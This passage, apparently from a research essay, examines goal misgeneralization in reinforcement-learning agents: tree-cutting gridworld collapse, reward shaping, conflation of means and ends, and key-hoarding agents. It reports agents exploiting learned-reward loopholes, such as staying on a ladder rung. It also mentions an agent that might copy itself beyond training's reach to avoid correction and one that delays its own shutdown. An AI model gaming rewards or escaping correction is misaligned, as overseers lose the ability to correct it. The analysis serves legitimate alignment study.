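
Here n is the number of trees standing and n_max is 10. In the main experiment, r_max, which sets the fastest growth, was 0.3, and r_min, the chance of growth on an empty grid, was one in a million. With three trees, log 4 / log 11 is 0.58, so the chance of growth is 0.3 × 0.58, or 0.17.

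| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait for the next tree |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.29 | 3.5 steps |
| 6 | 0.24 | 4.1 steps |
| 3 | 0.17 | 5.8 steps |
| 1 | 0.09 | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

Cutting a few trees from a full grid hardly affects regrowth, which slows by only about 16 per cent with six trees standing instead of nine. Cutting the last tree matters far more. On average, the grid refills from a single tree in about 50 steps, but if the agent cuts that tree, the next one takes a million steps to appear.

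The grid grows at most 0.29 trees per step, so no agent can cut more than that in the long run. A clumsy agent that cuts one tree every ten steps is far below this limit, and doubling its cutting rate permanently doubles its reward. A skilled agent can temporarily exceed the limit. With ten trees scattered at random, the nearest is typically two or three steps away, so an agent that always walks to the nearest tree cuts one every two or three steps, while the grid takes about three and a half to replace it. As the trees thin out, the walks get longer, but regrowth also slows and, by rough estimates, always stays below the cutting rate. When one tree remains, it is six or seven steps away on average, and the odds are slightly better than even that no other will grow before the agent reaches it.

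Suppose an agent cuts one tree every five steps, however many there are. While more than four trees are standing, regrowth outpaces the cutting and the grid stays nearly full, but with fewer than four, regrowth is too slow and the grid tends to empty. The agent can therefore cut sustainably at this rate for a long time, then face a sudden collapse if a run of bad luck takes the number of trees below four.

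### From a full grid to an empty one and back

Shah's team ran 256 copies of the grid in parallel with one shared policy, and each copy fetched the latest version every 128 steps. At first the agent moved at random and rarely cut anything, so most grids had ten trees. As the agent improved, reward rose and the number of trees fell. Around the peak in reward, the agent was still cutting on grids with one to three trees left, and most grids soon had none. Reward then stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually the agent stopped cutting indiscriminately when few trees were left, and both the trees and the reward recovered. By the end, the grids usually held six to nine trees, enough to keep regrowth at 84 per cent or more of its maximum.

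Running 256 copies of the grid in parallel probably helped the agent learn during the barren period, when nothing it did on an empty grid made any difference. A tree appears on a single empty grid about once every million steps, but across 256 empty grids one appears about every 3,900 steps. A few grids may also have kept some trees throughout. The agent could only learn that sparing the last tree was worthwhile on grids that had trees, and with a single grid it would have had far fewer chances to do so.

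Brief restraint also brings little benefit. Sparing the last tree for one step gives a 9 per cent chance of a second tree, so an agent that then resumes cutting immediately gains only about a tenth of a reward on average. An agent gains much more by holding back for dozens of steps, but it is unlikely to do that by chance. This may partly explain why the recovery took so long, though Shah and colleagues don't analyse it.

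In other runs the team set r_min to zero. The agent again cut down every tree, and because none could grow back, it never recovered. The two versions have the same rules until the last tree is cut down. The recovery in the main experiment therefore depended on the one-in-a-million chance that a tree would grow back, as well as on the agent's ability to learn.

### Affinity for trees

The number of trees an agent cuts doesn't show whether it is holding back, because on an empty grid it cuts nothing either way. Shah and colleagues therefore devised a measure they call affinity. They took the policy from various points in training and ran it for 200 steps on a grid with a fixed number of trees, where a new tree immediately replaced each one the agent cut. They compared its return with those of a random policy and of a greedy policy that goes after trees as fast as possible:

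affinity = (agent's return − random return) / (greedy return − random return)

An affinity of 0 roughly matches random movement, and 1 matches the greedy policy. If random movement brought in 10 trees, the greedy policy 60 and the agent 35, the agent's affinity would be 0.5. The team ran each policy 100 times for each number of trees from one to ten.

During the deforestation, the agent had a noticeable affinity for trees even with only one to three on the grid. By the time the trees began to recover, that affinity had dropped to nearly zero. At the end of training, the agent's affinity was near zero with one to six trees and rose sharply once there were seven. The agent had not simply become worse at cutting, since that would have lowered its affinity for every number of trees.

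Shah and colleagues note a weakness in the measure: an agent tends to cut nearby trees first, so the trees left standing in training are farther away than the randomly placed ones in the test. The test also replaces trees immediately, so the agent could cut one after another without slowing regrowth. With three trees in view, the mature agent still collects about as little as an agent moving at random. Much like the key collector, it kept up a behavior that was no longer useful, though it could not have told from a single view of the grid that the rules had changed.

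### One run and an unfinished replication

The published curves come from a single run. The team says it picked the run at random and saw the same phenomenon with other seeds, but it doesn't report how many seeds it tried or how long the barren periods lasted in those runs. The periods could vary a good deal in length, since they depend partly on when the rare new trees appear.

Shah's team released no code for the environment. Amy Andrews confirmed this with the team, then rebuilt the game from the paper's description. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024) describes her working version, which is in the style of the Procgen games and has an optional 20-by-20 grid and optional stumps that remain after a tree falls. Andrews had four weeks for the project, which was part of a course on AI alignment, and in that time she got an agent learning with PPO,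 the algorithm used for the key collector. Shah's team had used V-MPO.

The recorded run reached about 100,000 steps, or roughly an hour of play. The key collector trained for 200 million steps, so this run was far too short to expect a collapse and recovery. Andrews had not yet reproduced the deforestation or computed affinity, and planned a 30-hour run on a rented GPU for about £45.

No one seems to have published a replication. *jaxgmg*, an open software library for studying goal misgeneralization, has versions of the key and shield environments but no environment with trees. Its list of planned additions includes "Forest recovery".

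### What the agent got wrong

Tree Gridworld began as another shield experiment. In the same reply to Kaufmann about how much adjusting the results had needed, Shah recalled that the team wanted to show the problem from Monster Gridworld in an agent that never stops learning. They couldn't find a training algorithm that worked, and the agent typically didn't even learn to collect shields. After trying for quite a while to fix this, they removed the shields and found that the simpler environment could "still show a similar issue".

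The shields were the instrumental item, and the tree-cutting agent has none. It spends its time on exactly what it is rewarded for, since cutting any tree, including the last one, earns a point.

While the agent was slow, cutting faster always increased its reward, but once it could cut trees faster than they grew back, cutting faster emptied the grid. The agent overvalued speed as a means to reward only in a loose sense, because it could not pursue speed for its own sake while neglecting the reward that each cut brought in.

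The tree experiment is better evidence of overharvesting than of overvaluing instrumental items. The item with instrumental value in this environment is a standing tree, and the agent undervalued it. Leaving nine trees standing instead of eight means one fewer cut now but 0.013 more trees per step from then on, so it breaks even after about 76 steps. Leaving one tree instead of none breaks even after about 12. A standing tree becomes more valuable as the others disappear, whereas a key becomes less valuable as the chests run out. In both cases the agent acted as if the item's value did not depend on how many other trees or chests were left, but only the key collector pursued something useless.

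### A wrong goal or a lesson not yet learned

Shah and colleagues classify the collapse as goal misgeneralization. They argue that until reward peaked, the agent was so bad at cutting trees that training always pushed it to get better. That training was consistent with both the intended goal of cutting sustainably and the goal of cutting as fast as possible. Once the agent was skilled enough for the two goals to lead to different behavior, it acted on something close to the second.

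A simpler explanation is that the agent had not yet learned what happens when the trees run out. Before the collapse, the critic had been trained on few or no empty grids, so it estimated their value from grids that still had trees. If it valued an empty grid at, say, 20 points, about the same as a grid with one tree, then cutting the last tree appeared to gain a point and lose nothing. On this account, the agent had to run out of trees to learn that an empty grid is worth almost nothing, after which sparing the last tree could have the higher estimated value.

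If the discount factor was low enough, the agent would have given so little weight to future rewards that cutting everything at once was the best policy, not a mistake. Shah and colleagues don't state the factor. They say they took their settings from the Atari experiments in *V-MPO* (2019), with some listed changes that don't include the discount factor. Those experiments used 0.997 for agents that learned one game and 0.99 for agents that learned many.

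The agent could spare the last tree, wait 50 steps for the grid to fill and then cut a tree every four steps. Its discounted return would be about 70 with a discount factor of 0.997 and about 15 with a factor of 0.99, compared with 1 for cutting the last tree immediately. Cutting it immediately gives the higher return only if the factor is below about 0.95, so discounting is unlikely to explain the overcutting.

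A similar experiment somewhat supports the view that the agent lacked experience. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained agents to gather apples that grow back faster when more apples are nearby. A cleared area stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps and the game restores all the apples. A lone agent's returns improved steadily, and it learned a nearly optimal policy. It could overharvest, see the consequences within the episode and start again with a full stock, so it never had to learn during a long period without apples. The comparison is loose because the two experiments also used different algorithms, and the apples could run out in one area while others stayed productive.

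Groups of agents in the same game did see their harvest collapse. At the low point they gathered fewer than half as many apples as when they moved at random. But they had an additional problem, because an agent that spared an apple might only be leaving it for another agent to take. They recovered as they learned to knock one another out of the game for 25 steps at a time, which reduced the number of harvesters.

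The tree cutter's recovery shows that the reward was good enough to teach sustainable cutting and that the network could learn it. It doesn't show which account of the collapse is right, because the agent would cut less whether further training corrected a bad estimate or replaced one goal with another.

The recovery also bears on whether the collapse counts as goal misgeneralization under the team's own definition. Shah and colleagues require that the agent already be capable of the intended task, meaning that it could learn to do the task well with little extra training compared with learning it from scratch. The capability they list for the tree cutter is cutting at a given speed, which doesn't include knowing how to adjust that speed to the number of trees. The long barren period might suggest that the agent had a lot left to learn, but it may have spent much of that time waiting for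 trees. Retraining the agent from the reward peak on full grids, alongside an untrained one, would show how much it still had to learn. Without that test, the label "goal misgeneralization" is plausible but not established.

### When learning never stops

In the forum post *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, Shah's team argues, crediting Evan Hubinger, that an agent that keeps learning may still do serious harm before it corrects a wrong goal. Whenever a system acts, its past experience is its training and the present situation is a test, so it can always meet a situation that its experience did not prepare it for. It might then do something that prevents further correction, such as starting a copy of itself on a server that the training process does not reach. In the version where trees could not regrow once none were left, the tree-cutting agent ended up in a similar position just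 by cutting them all, since its training continued but it had nothing left to learn from.

Continued learning also limits what a test can establish. At the start of training the agent's affinity for trees was about zero, so an inspector would have found it harmless. In the 2026 conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan warns that many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single, static model. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that developers can choose the tasks they train a language model on before release, but an agent that learns on the job also learns from whatever work it is given, and some of that work may reward bad behaviour. The tree cutter did not have this problem, because its reward was correct throughout.

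An earlier goal may leave traces even after later training corrects an agent's behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze, and then trained most of them again with a different object. When offered pairs of objects afterwards, the retrained agents still favoured features of the first goal, even features that the second goal lacked. The second round of training did not penalise the old preference, because the mazes contained only the new object. The tree cutter, however, lost a great deal of reward when it cut the last tree, so training discouraged its habit more strongly. Testing it on a larger grid, or with trees that look different, would show whether any of the habit survived.

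## What it means to treat a means as an end

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the philosopher John Stuart Mill used money to illustrate how a means can become an end. Money has no more worth of its own than a pile of pebbles, and people want it at first for what it buys. But the desire to have it is often stronger than the desire to spend it, and can keep growing while the desire for the things it buys fades. Mill concluded that for people who want money for itself, it has become part of their happiness.

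In the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore objected that coins cannot be part of a feeling, and that Mill had erased the distinction between a means to an end and a part of that end. Moore attributed this to a confusion between what is desirable and what people desire. The two are easier to separate in reinforcement learning, where the reward records what the designers consider desirable, and a second formula, which may include a term for keys, can describe what an agent acts to maximise. Research on bonuses shows when such a term turns a key into an end and when it doesn't.

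### Bonuses the agent has to repay

An agent that gets a reward only for the final achievement may take a long time to reach it by chance. Designers therefore sometimes add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. The agent can end up pursuing these instead of the final achievement. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives the example of a football robot that earns a reward for touching the ball and ends up vibrating against it without ever trying to score. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

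In the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the bicycle problem to a few states in a row. The agent loses 1 point for every step and gets 100 for reaching the goal. If it also gets a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, it gains 2 points by stepping forward and loses 1 by stepping back, so it gains a point on every round trip. Without discounting, it scores more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

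The slides present a 1999 paper of the same name by Ng, Harada and Russell, which solves the problem. They give each state a number, called its potential and written Φ, and pay the agent only for changes in potential:

bonus = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

The policies that are best with these bonuses are exactly the ones that are best without them. Over an episode of N steps, every potential along the way enters the total once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. These cancel out, and the bonuses add up to

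γᴺ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The agent cannot change its first state, so if the last state has a potential of zero, the bonuses change the return by the same amount whatever the agent does. In Klassen's example, the agent would now lose 3 extra points on each step back, so a round trip would reduce its score by 2 points, as it did without bonuses.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved, conversely, that any other kind of bonus can make an inferior policy the best one, unless the designers know something about the environment that rules this out.

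In the game with keys and chests, the potential could be 0.5 for each key the agent holds. Picking up a key then earns a bonus of about 0.5. Opening a chest uses up the key, so the agent gets 1 for the chest but loses 0.5. With γ at 0.999, it also loses 0.0005 for every step it carries the key. After discounting, the bonus and these losses add up to exactly zero.

A surplus key never opens a chest, so the environment can only remove the bonus for it when the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows what happens when designers omit this step. In one example, the agent chooses between two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If γ is above about 0.1, the bonus makes the agent prefer the state with no reward. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an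 episode stops. In the key game, the agent would then lose 0.5 for every key it still held at the end, so a detour for a spare key would only delay it. Leaving out this final subtraction would reward the agent for hoarding, even if the designer applied the formula correctly at every other step.

Designers can therefore reward a means without turning it into an end. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent had to pick up numbered flags in order before going to its goal, and the potential rose with each flag. Ng, Harada and Russell found that such potentials could make learning much faster.

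The critic in an actor-critic agent does something similar. For each step, training credits the actor with the reward plus a bonus that is later taken back, using the critic's estimate as the potential. In the earlier example, the bonus for stepping onto a key was 0.30. If the episode then ended with the key unused, the estimate would drop from 0.90 to zero and training would subtract 0.90 from the actor's credit. Keys become attractive to the actor during training, but this way of passing credit back does not change which policy is best.

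An agent with a repaid bonus for keys behaves like one that starts out too optimistic about keys and corrects itself with experience. This follows from a proof in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011), which compares two learners that estimate the return from each action in each state. One gets bonuses based on a potential, while the other gets none but starts with estimates for each state that are higher by that state's potential. Wiewiora proved that, given the same experiences, the two correct their estimates by the same amounts and, under almost all common rules for choosing actions, are equally likely to take any given action next. The proof applies to learners that store their estimates in a table, so it is only a guide to what neural networks do.

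### Bonuses the agent keeps

Suppose instead that the environment gives a bonus b for each key and never deducts it later. In the earlier case, a spare key is 25 steps down a side corridor and the last chest is 10 steps away. If opening the chest ends the episode, the agent can only get the bonus by fetching the key first. With γ at 0.999, going straight to the chest yields 0.990 and fetching the key first yields 0.942 + 0.975b. The detour yields more if b is above about 0.05, a twentieth of the reward for a chest. If the episode continues after the last chest, the agent can collect the spare keys afterwards, and any positive bonus makes that worthwhile because no other reward is left.

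The kept bonus is a precise model of terminal value. An agent that maximises its reward for chests plus b for every key will fetch the spare key even if it correctly predicts that the key will open nothing. The size of b shows how much chest reward it would give up for a key. Experience with surplus keys would discourage an agent that was over-optimistic about their usefulness, but it does not discourage this one, because every key adds b to the total it maximises. The weight w that described the shield collectors' choices is likewise a kept bonus of w points per shield.

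Language models provide recent examples. Some developers train them with a process reward model, which scores each step of a written solution as well as, or instead of, the final answer. The steps are a means to a correct answer. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes training in which the average score of the steps made up 40 per cent of the reward and a verdict on the solution made up the rest. As the reward rose, the solutions grew longer. The model first solved one problem in 19 steps, but later in training it used 39, splitting simple additions into several calculations. Easy steps are likely to score well, so adding more probably raised the average.

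*Stop Summation* (2025) reports a model that ended up "only thinking, not solving". The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) identifies adding up the step rewards as a primary cause of failures like this. *Stop Summation* instead judges each point in a solution by the lowest step reward still to come. Padding a solution with extra steps can then lower the result but never raise it.

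### A reward mixed with value

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, ask how much harm a small mistake of this kind can do. They consider a proxy reward, one that the designers use in place of the true reward, and define it as conflating reward and value if

c × proxy reward + k = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

in every state. Here c is a positive number and k is any number. They only stretch and shift the scale, which does not affect the ranking of policies. The number β, greater than 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation. At 0.1, the proxy is nine parts true reward to one part value.

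An agent that treats a means as an end receives part of a state's value as reward at every step it spends there, whereas a shaping bonus is later subtracted. Using the value as a shaping potential would reward the agent only for changes in value and leave the best policy unchanged.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a three-state environment. The agent runs forever, and its score is its average reward per step, without discounting. Value therefore means the total by which future rewards exceed or fall short of the best possible average. The environment has two parameters, the reward M at the goal and the chance ε of leaving the common state on each attempt. The table gives the figures for M = 20 and ε = 0.01, with the value of the common state set to zero.

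| State | True reward | Value | Where the agent can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | It can stay, or try to reach the intermediate state with a 1 per cent chance of success |
| Intermediate state | −1 | 18.6 | It can stay, or move to the goal |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 | It always returns to the common state |

The agent loses a point in the intermediate state, but that state has almost the same value as the goal because the goal is one step away. The best policy is always to move on. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19 points. The average reward is 19/102, or about 0.19 per step.

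Suppose the proxy reward is the same as the true reward except in the intermediate state, where it is x instead of −1. An agent that keeps moving averages (20 + x)/102 in proxy reward, and one that stays in the intermediate state averages x. Staying earns more proxy reward if x is above 20/101, or about 0.2. An agent that maximises the proxy then enters the intermediate state and never leaves. Its true average reward is −1, the lowest any policy can have in this environment.

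A proxy reward of 0.2 is only 1 per cent of the reward at the goal, but it is enough because the agent can collect it at every step, while each visit to the goal is followed by about 100 steps without any reward.

Slight conflation has the same effect. With the values in the table, the agent stays in the intermediate state once β is above about 0.061, a level at which the proxy is still almost 94 per cent true reward. For large M and small ε, the threshold is roughly 1/M + ε. With a goal worth 1,000 and a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving the common state, the threshold falls to about 0.2 per cent.

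The paper's main theorem is that, however small the degree of conflation, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof guarantees this when ε is less than a third of the degree and M is more than 9 divided by the degree squared. These limits are stricter than necessary. For a degree of 0.1, they require M to be above 900, but an M of 12 is enough when ε is 0.01.

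Designers may deliberately include some instrumental value in a reward to speed up learning. Instrumental value can also end up in a reward that a program learns from people's choices. For example, someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may prefer the taste, or may dislike vegetables but want to stay healthy. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the program infers rewards within the clips that would explain their choices. If people also consider how well placed the agent is at the end of each clip, the program wrongly counts good prospects as reward.

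In the extreme case, each clip is one step long and unlimited comparisons link all the states. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward then equals the value plus a constant, so β is 1. With ε at 0.01, an agent trained on this reward would stay in the intermediate state whenever the goal was worth more than about 1.01. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

### The agent that stayed on the ladder

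In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that stayed on the top rung indefinitely because its learned reward function rewarded it for being there. They explain that it could return to the top rung any number of times but finish the level only once.

This agent comes from experiments by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They took a reward function that had already trained one agent successfully, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Montezuma's Revenge, Hero and Private Eye, the new agents exploited loopholes, so their learned reward rose while their real score fell sharply. In Private Eye, the agent paced back and forth below the window where a suspect was hiding, although it sometimes jumped up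 and missed. Marklund's team suspects that the learned reward function also rewarded almost catching the suspect, which they regard as a separate problem.

Loopholes did not persist when Ibarz and colleagues kept updating the reward function during training. As soon as an agent began to exploit a loophole often, new comparisons could lower the reward for that behaviour.

The ladder fits the three-state example well, but people's expectations may not explain the faulty reward. In most of these experiments, a program compared the clips using the game's true score, so no person judged the agent's prospects. Ibarz's team attributes the loopholes to learned rewards that came at slightly the wrong time. Each clip lasted 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds, and a clip in which the agent scores may also show what it did just before, so the program could easily credit some of the points to the approach. Some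 runs also used automatic comparisons that ranked clips of an expert player above the agent's early attempts, which could have made any part of the expert's route look rewarding. Whatever the source of the error, the agent received a learned reward for a means that the game did not reward.

### When overvaluing a means does severe harm

Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment sensitive to conflating means with ends. First, some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often. Second, other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average. Keys and shields only partly meet these conditions. The averages in the table below are rough estimates for a competent agent.

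| | Three states | Keys and chests | Apples and shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the high reward hard to repeat? | Yes, it takes about 100 steps to return | Yes, each chest opens only once | No, new apples keep appearing |
| Is the means easy to repeat? | Yes, the agent can stay | Picking up a key is not, but holding one is | Up to a point, because the agent can hold ten shields |
| How does its reward compare with the average? | −1 against 0.19 | 0 against 0.05 | 0 against 0.2 |

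The harm from overvaluing keys depends on whether the agent overvalues picking them up or holding them. If it keeps a bonus for picking up keys, the bonus runs out when the maze has no keys left. Until then, collecting keys delays opening chests, which reduced the return by about 7 per cent in the earlier example with ten keys and five chests. A bonus for holding a key is closer to conflation as the paper defines it, because the agent collects it at every step until it uses the key to open a chest. With 100 steps left, a bonus of just over 0.01 per step would be enough to make the agent keep the key and leave the last chest closed. An agent that overvalued holding keys could therefore lose all its rewards for chests, while one that overvalued picking them up would lose little unless time ran out.

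With shields, the first condition fails because the agent can always get another apple, so a small bonus for shields hardly affects what it does. If a shield were worth 1 per cent of an apple once the monsters were gone, an agent choosing by points per step would take one only if it were more than 100 times closer than the nearest apple. Even an agent that valued shields as much as apples would, by the earlier estimate, collect only about 30 per cent fewer apples. In the three-state example, by contrast, a proxy reward of 1 per cent of the goal's was enough to produce the worst possible result.

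Neither game penalises the agent for collecting something useless, so an agent that ignores chests or apples at worst earns nothing. In the three-state example, the agent loses a point for every step it spends on the means.

Marklund and colleagues also give two hypothetical cases that fit their conditions better. In the first, an AI therapist has patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder practise resisting a compulsion, at first for perhaps a minute and later for longer. If its learned reward function also rewarded the short exercises, the therapist might repeat them indefinitely instead of moving on to longer ones, since a cured patient would no longer need it. In the second, an agent's goal is to shut down. If it earned some reward for every step towards shutting down, it might stay on to keep taking such steps.

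These cases are illustrations, and the theorem applies only to the three-state environment. Marklund's team expects the problem to occur more widely but leaves a general theorem to future work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

More importantly, the reward itself is wrong in this model, unlike in the gridworld experiments. The agent on the ladder collected a high learned reward by staying where it was, so further training on the same reward would have strengthened the behaviour. The gridworld agents never received a reward for keys or shields, so further training in mazes with surplus keys would have discouraged the hoarding. The conflation result applies to a gridworld agent only if something the agent learned functions as the faulty reward does.

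## A goal, a wrong estimate or a habit

Nobody rewarded the key collector for keys, so if it came to value them for their own sake, its network must have learned something that works like a reward for keys. It may instead have learned a wrong estimate of what keys lead to, or simply a habit of responding to the sight of them. In a small enough level, all three would produce the same behavior.

### One detour, three models

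Suppose an agent holding one key stands at a junction. The last chest is 10 steps to the right, and a spare key lies 2 steps up a side corridor. Opening the chest gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.999. Going straight to the chest yields a discounted return of 0.990. Fetching the spare key first takes 14 steps in all and yields 0.986.

An agent that treats keys as an end acts as if each key carried its own reward, like the kept bonus described earlier. If that reward is 0.1, the detour is worth 1.086 to the agent and the straight route 0.990, so it fetches the key. It would do so for any bonus above about 0.004, even if it correctly predicted that the key would open nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the proxy goal in their version of the game as a reward for keys as well as chests.

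An agent with a wrong estimate maximises only the reward for chests. In training, nearly every key opened a chest, so the agent estimates that the spare key will earn about 0.9 later, no matter how few chests are left. Fetching the key now delays the chest by 4 steps, while coming back for it after opening the chest would take 12, so the agent estimates a slightly higher return from taking the key first.

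An agent with a habit follows a rule without estimating how much reward a key or chest will bring. If there are keys in the maze, it steps towards the nearest one. If there are none and it holds a key, it steps towards the nearest chest.

The last three agents in this table take the same 14 steps. The figures are the returns each agent expects by its own standard.

| Agent | Straight to the chest | Spare key first |
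|---|---|---|
| Correct estimate | 0.990 | 0.986 |
| Keys as an end | 0.990 | 1.086 |
| Wrong estimate | 1.870 | 1.874 |
| Habit | none | none |

More observation would not necessarily reveal which kind of agent it is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits behaviour into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into actions. It proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For a given policy, one such pair of reward function and planner has no reward and a fixed response to each situation, which is a pure habit. Another gives a reward of 1 for every action the policy takes, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. A third gives a penalty for every action the policy takes, and its planner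 picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Choosing the simplest pair doesn't help, because the odd pairs are among the simplest and the ones people would find reasonable are more complex. An observer therefore has to assume something about how well the agent plans, and behaviour alone cannot justify that assumption.

The three agents in the example are easier to tell apart because each has a fixed reward and a fixed way of choosing. If the spare key lay 4 steps up the corridor instead of 2, the agent with the wrong estimate would open the chest first. The agent with the bonus would still fetch the key from up to about 50 steps away, and the agent with the habit would fetch it from any distance. Langosco and colleagues report that the key collector went out of its way to take all the keys before opening the last chest. This favours a goal or a habit over this particular wrong estimate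 only slightly, because they don't report how far away the keys and chests were.

### Estimates and habits

Psychologists disagree about whether acting on an outdated estimate is a habit. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes an account in which it is. In this account, the agent stores a long-run value for each action in each context and picks actions by those values, without consulting its current needs or its knowledge of how the world works. The account fits experiments in which extensively trained animals kept performing a task when the outcome had lost its value or no longer depended on what they did.

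*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects that such an agent is still driven by the value of outcomes, whereas a habit is independent of them. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* also describes a tendency to repeat actions merely because one has performed them often, which is value-free and not directly dependent on past rewards.

The habit agent in the example has a habit in the stricter sense, since its rule contains no estimate. The trained key collector is harder to classify. Rewards shaped its policy, but its actor outputs only probabilities for its next move. It might estimate something like a key's value when computing those probabilities, or it might map the image of a key directly to a move.

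### The argument that the keys became an end

The argument that an instrumental goal turned into a terminal one has three premises:

1. The agent pursues keys competently.
2. It goes on pursuing them when they are useless.
3. It does so at a cost in the reward it was trained on.

The recorded behaviour mostly supports the first premise. The key collector found its way to keys in mazes it had never seen, although nobody measured how direct its routes were. Shah and colleagues set a demanding standard for their own examples by requiring some non-trivial task on which the agent scores close to the best possible. The agents trained on 25-step episodes could meet this standard only on a task that rewards both apples and shields, but gives less for shields. The paper doesn't report the best possible score for such a task.

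The second premise is true of the key collector, which took all the keys when it could use only half. It is only partly true of the shield collectors. Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on longer episodes picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random, which suggests that they were no longer seeking shields. The agents trained on 25-step episodes picked up more shields than a random agent but still preferred apples.

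Without the third premise, the other two would prove little. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse that may be looking for cheese in a maze that has none. Every route is equally good for finding cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. Similarly, gathering keys after opening the last chest would fit the intended goal perfectly, because the agent would have nothing better to do. The key collector gathered its surplus keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. But even a long detour reduced that reward by only about 5 per cent, and training may tolerate errors of that size. The 25-step agents ended up with fewer apples because of their behaviour.

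Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. In the example, the agent with the wrong estimate and the agent with the habit also pursue a useless key competently and to their own disadvantage. The argument needs a fourth premise, that the agent registers that the key will open nothing and fetches it anyway. The key collector's image of the maze contained enough information to work out that the key would open nothing, but no experiment has shown that the network used that information.

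A commenter in *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?* calls these failures of capability rather than of alignment. On this view, the environment changed and the shield collector couldn't learn about the change, so its failure is unsurprising. The best reply is that the 100-step agents couldn't learn during the test either, yet they turned to apples once the monsters were gone. Shah and colleagues add that the 25-step agents had the relevant information in training, where they got rewards for apples and never for shields. So an agent with the right training didn't need to learn during the test. But this doesn't show that the 25-step agents wanted shields, because an agent can also form a wrong estimate from adequate information.

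### Shields half wanted

The agents turned towards apples when the monsters disappeared, which at first seems to be evidence that they did not value shields for their own sake, as a terminal goal.

A defender of the terminal-goal explanation can answer that the agent valued a shield both for protection and for its own sake, with the latter given by the weight w in the earlier formula. After the last monster, only w remained, and an agent with w between 0 and 1 would mostly choose apples.

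A wrong estimate explains the same pattern even if the agent doesn't value shields for their own sake. Suppose the agent learned that a shield saves it about 2 points when there are five monsters and 1 point when there are two. If its network extends this trend in a straight line, it will estimate that a shield saves a third of a point when there are no monsters. The true saving is zero, so the agent will behave as if it valued shields at a third of an apple. Networks don't have to extend trends in straight lines, but nothing in short training episodes forces the estimate to drop to exactly zero.

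A habit could also weaken on a grid without monsters. The 25-step agents learned to go for shields on grids that had monsters, so a grid that looks different may trigger the response less strongly.

Shah and colleagues also found partial adjustment of this kind in Gopher, a large language model. They showed it ten worked examples of sums with exactly two unknown numbers, in which a computer asks for both numbers before giving the answer. Gopher then asked the right number of questions for sums with one or three unknowns, but with no unknowns it still asked a redundant question, such as "What's 6?", before answering. Gopher got no reward for asking questions in this experiment, so an agent can keep taking a useless step without ever having been rewarded for the goal that step served.

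### Chasing pictures of keys

The key collector sometimes went to the pictures of keys in its inventory display and stayed there for the rest of the episode. This looks like a habit, because the sight of a key triggers the approach even when it achieves nothing.

But an agent that treated keys as an end might also chase the pictures if it mistook them for keys in the maze. It could persist without an especially strong desire for keys, because the network had no memory and could not register that the last 30 steps had brought it no closer to another one. A wrong estimate can explain the chase only if the agent also mistook the pictures for keys in the maze.

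The habit explanation also has a difficulty. The display shows a key whenever the agent holds one, and in training the agent regularly carried keys to chests. If it had simply learned to step towards any key it saw, it would never have opened a chest. For the habit explanation to hold, the agent must have learned to ignore the display in ordinary conditions, and the habit must have extended to the display only when it showed a whole row of keys or when the maze had none left. That is possible, but it is an extra assumption, as the mistaken perception is for the goal explanation.

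Keys can also attract an agent that was never trained on the particular game. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square on small grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. It made few wrong moves, but 75 per cent of them were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs.

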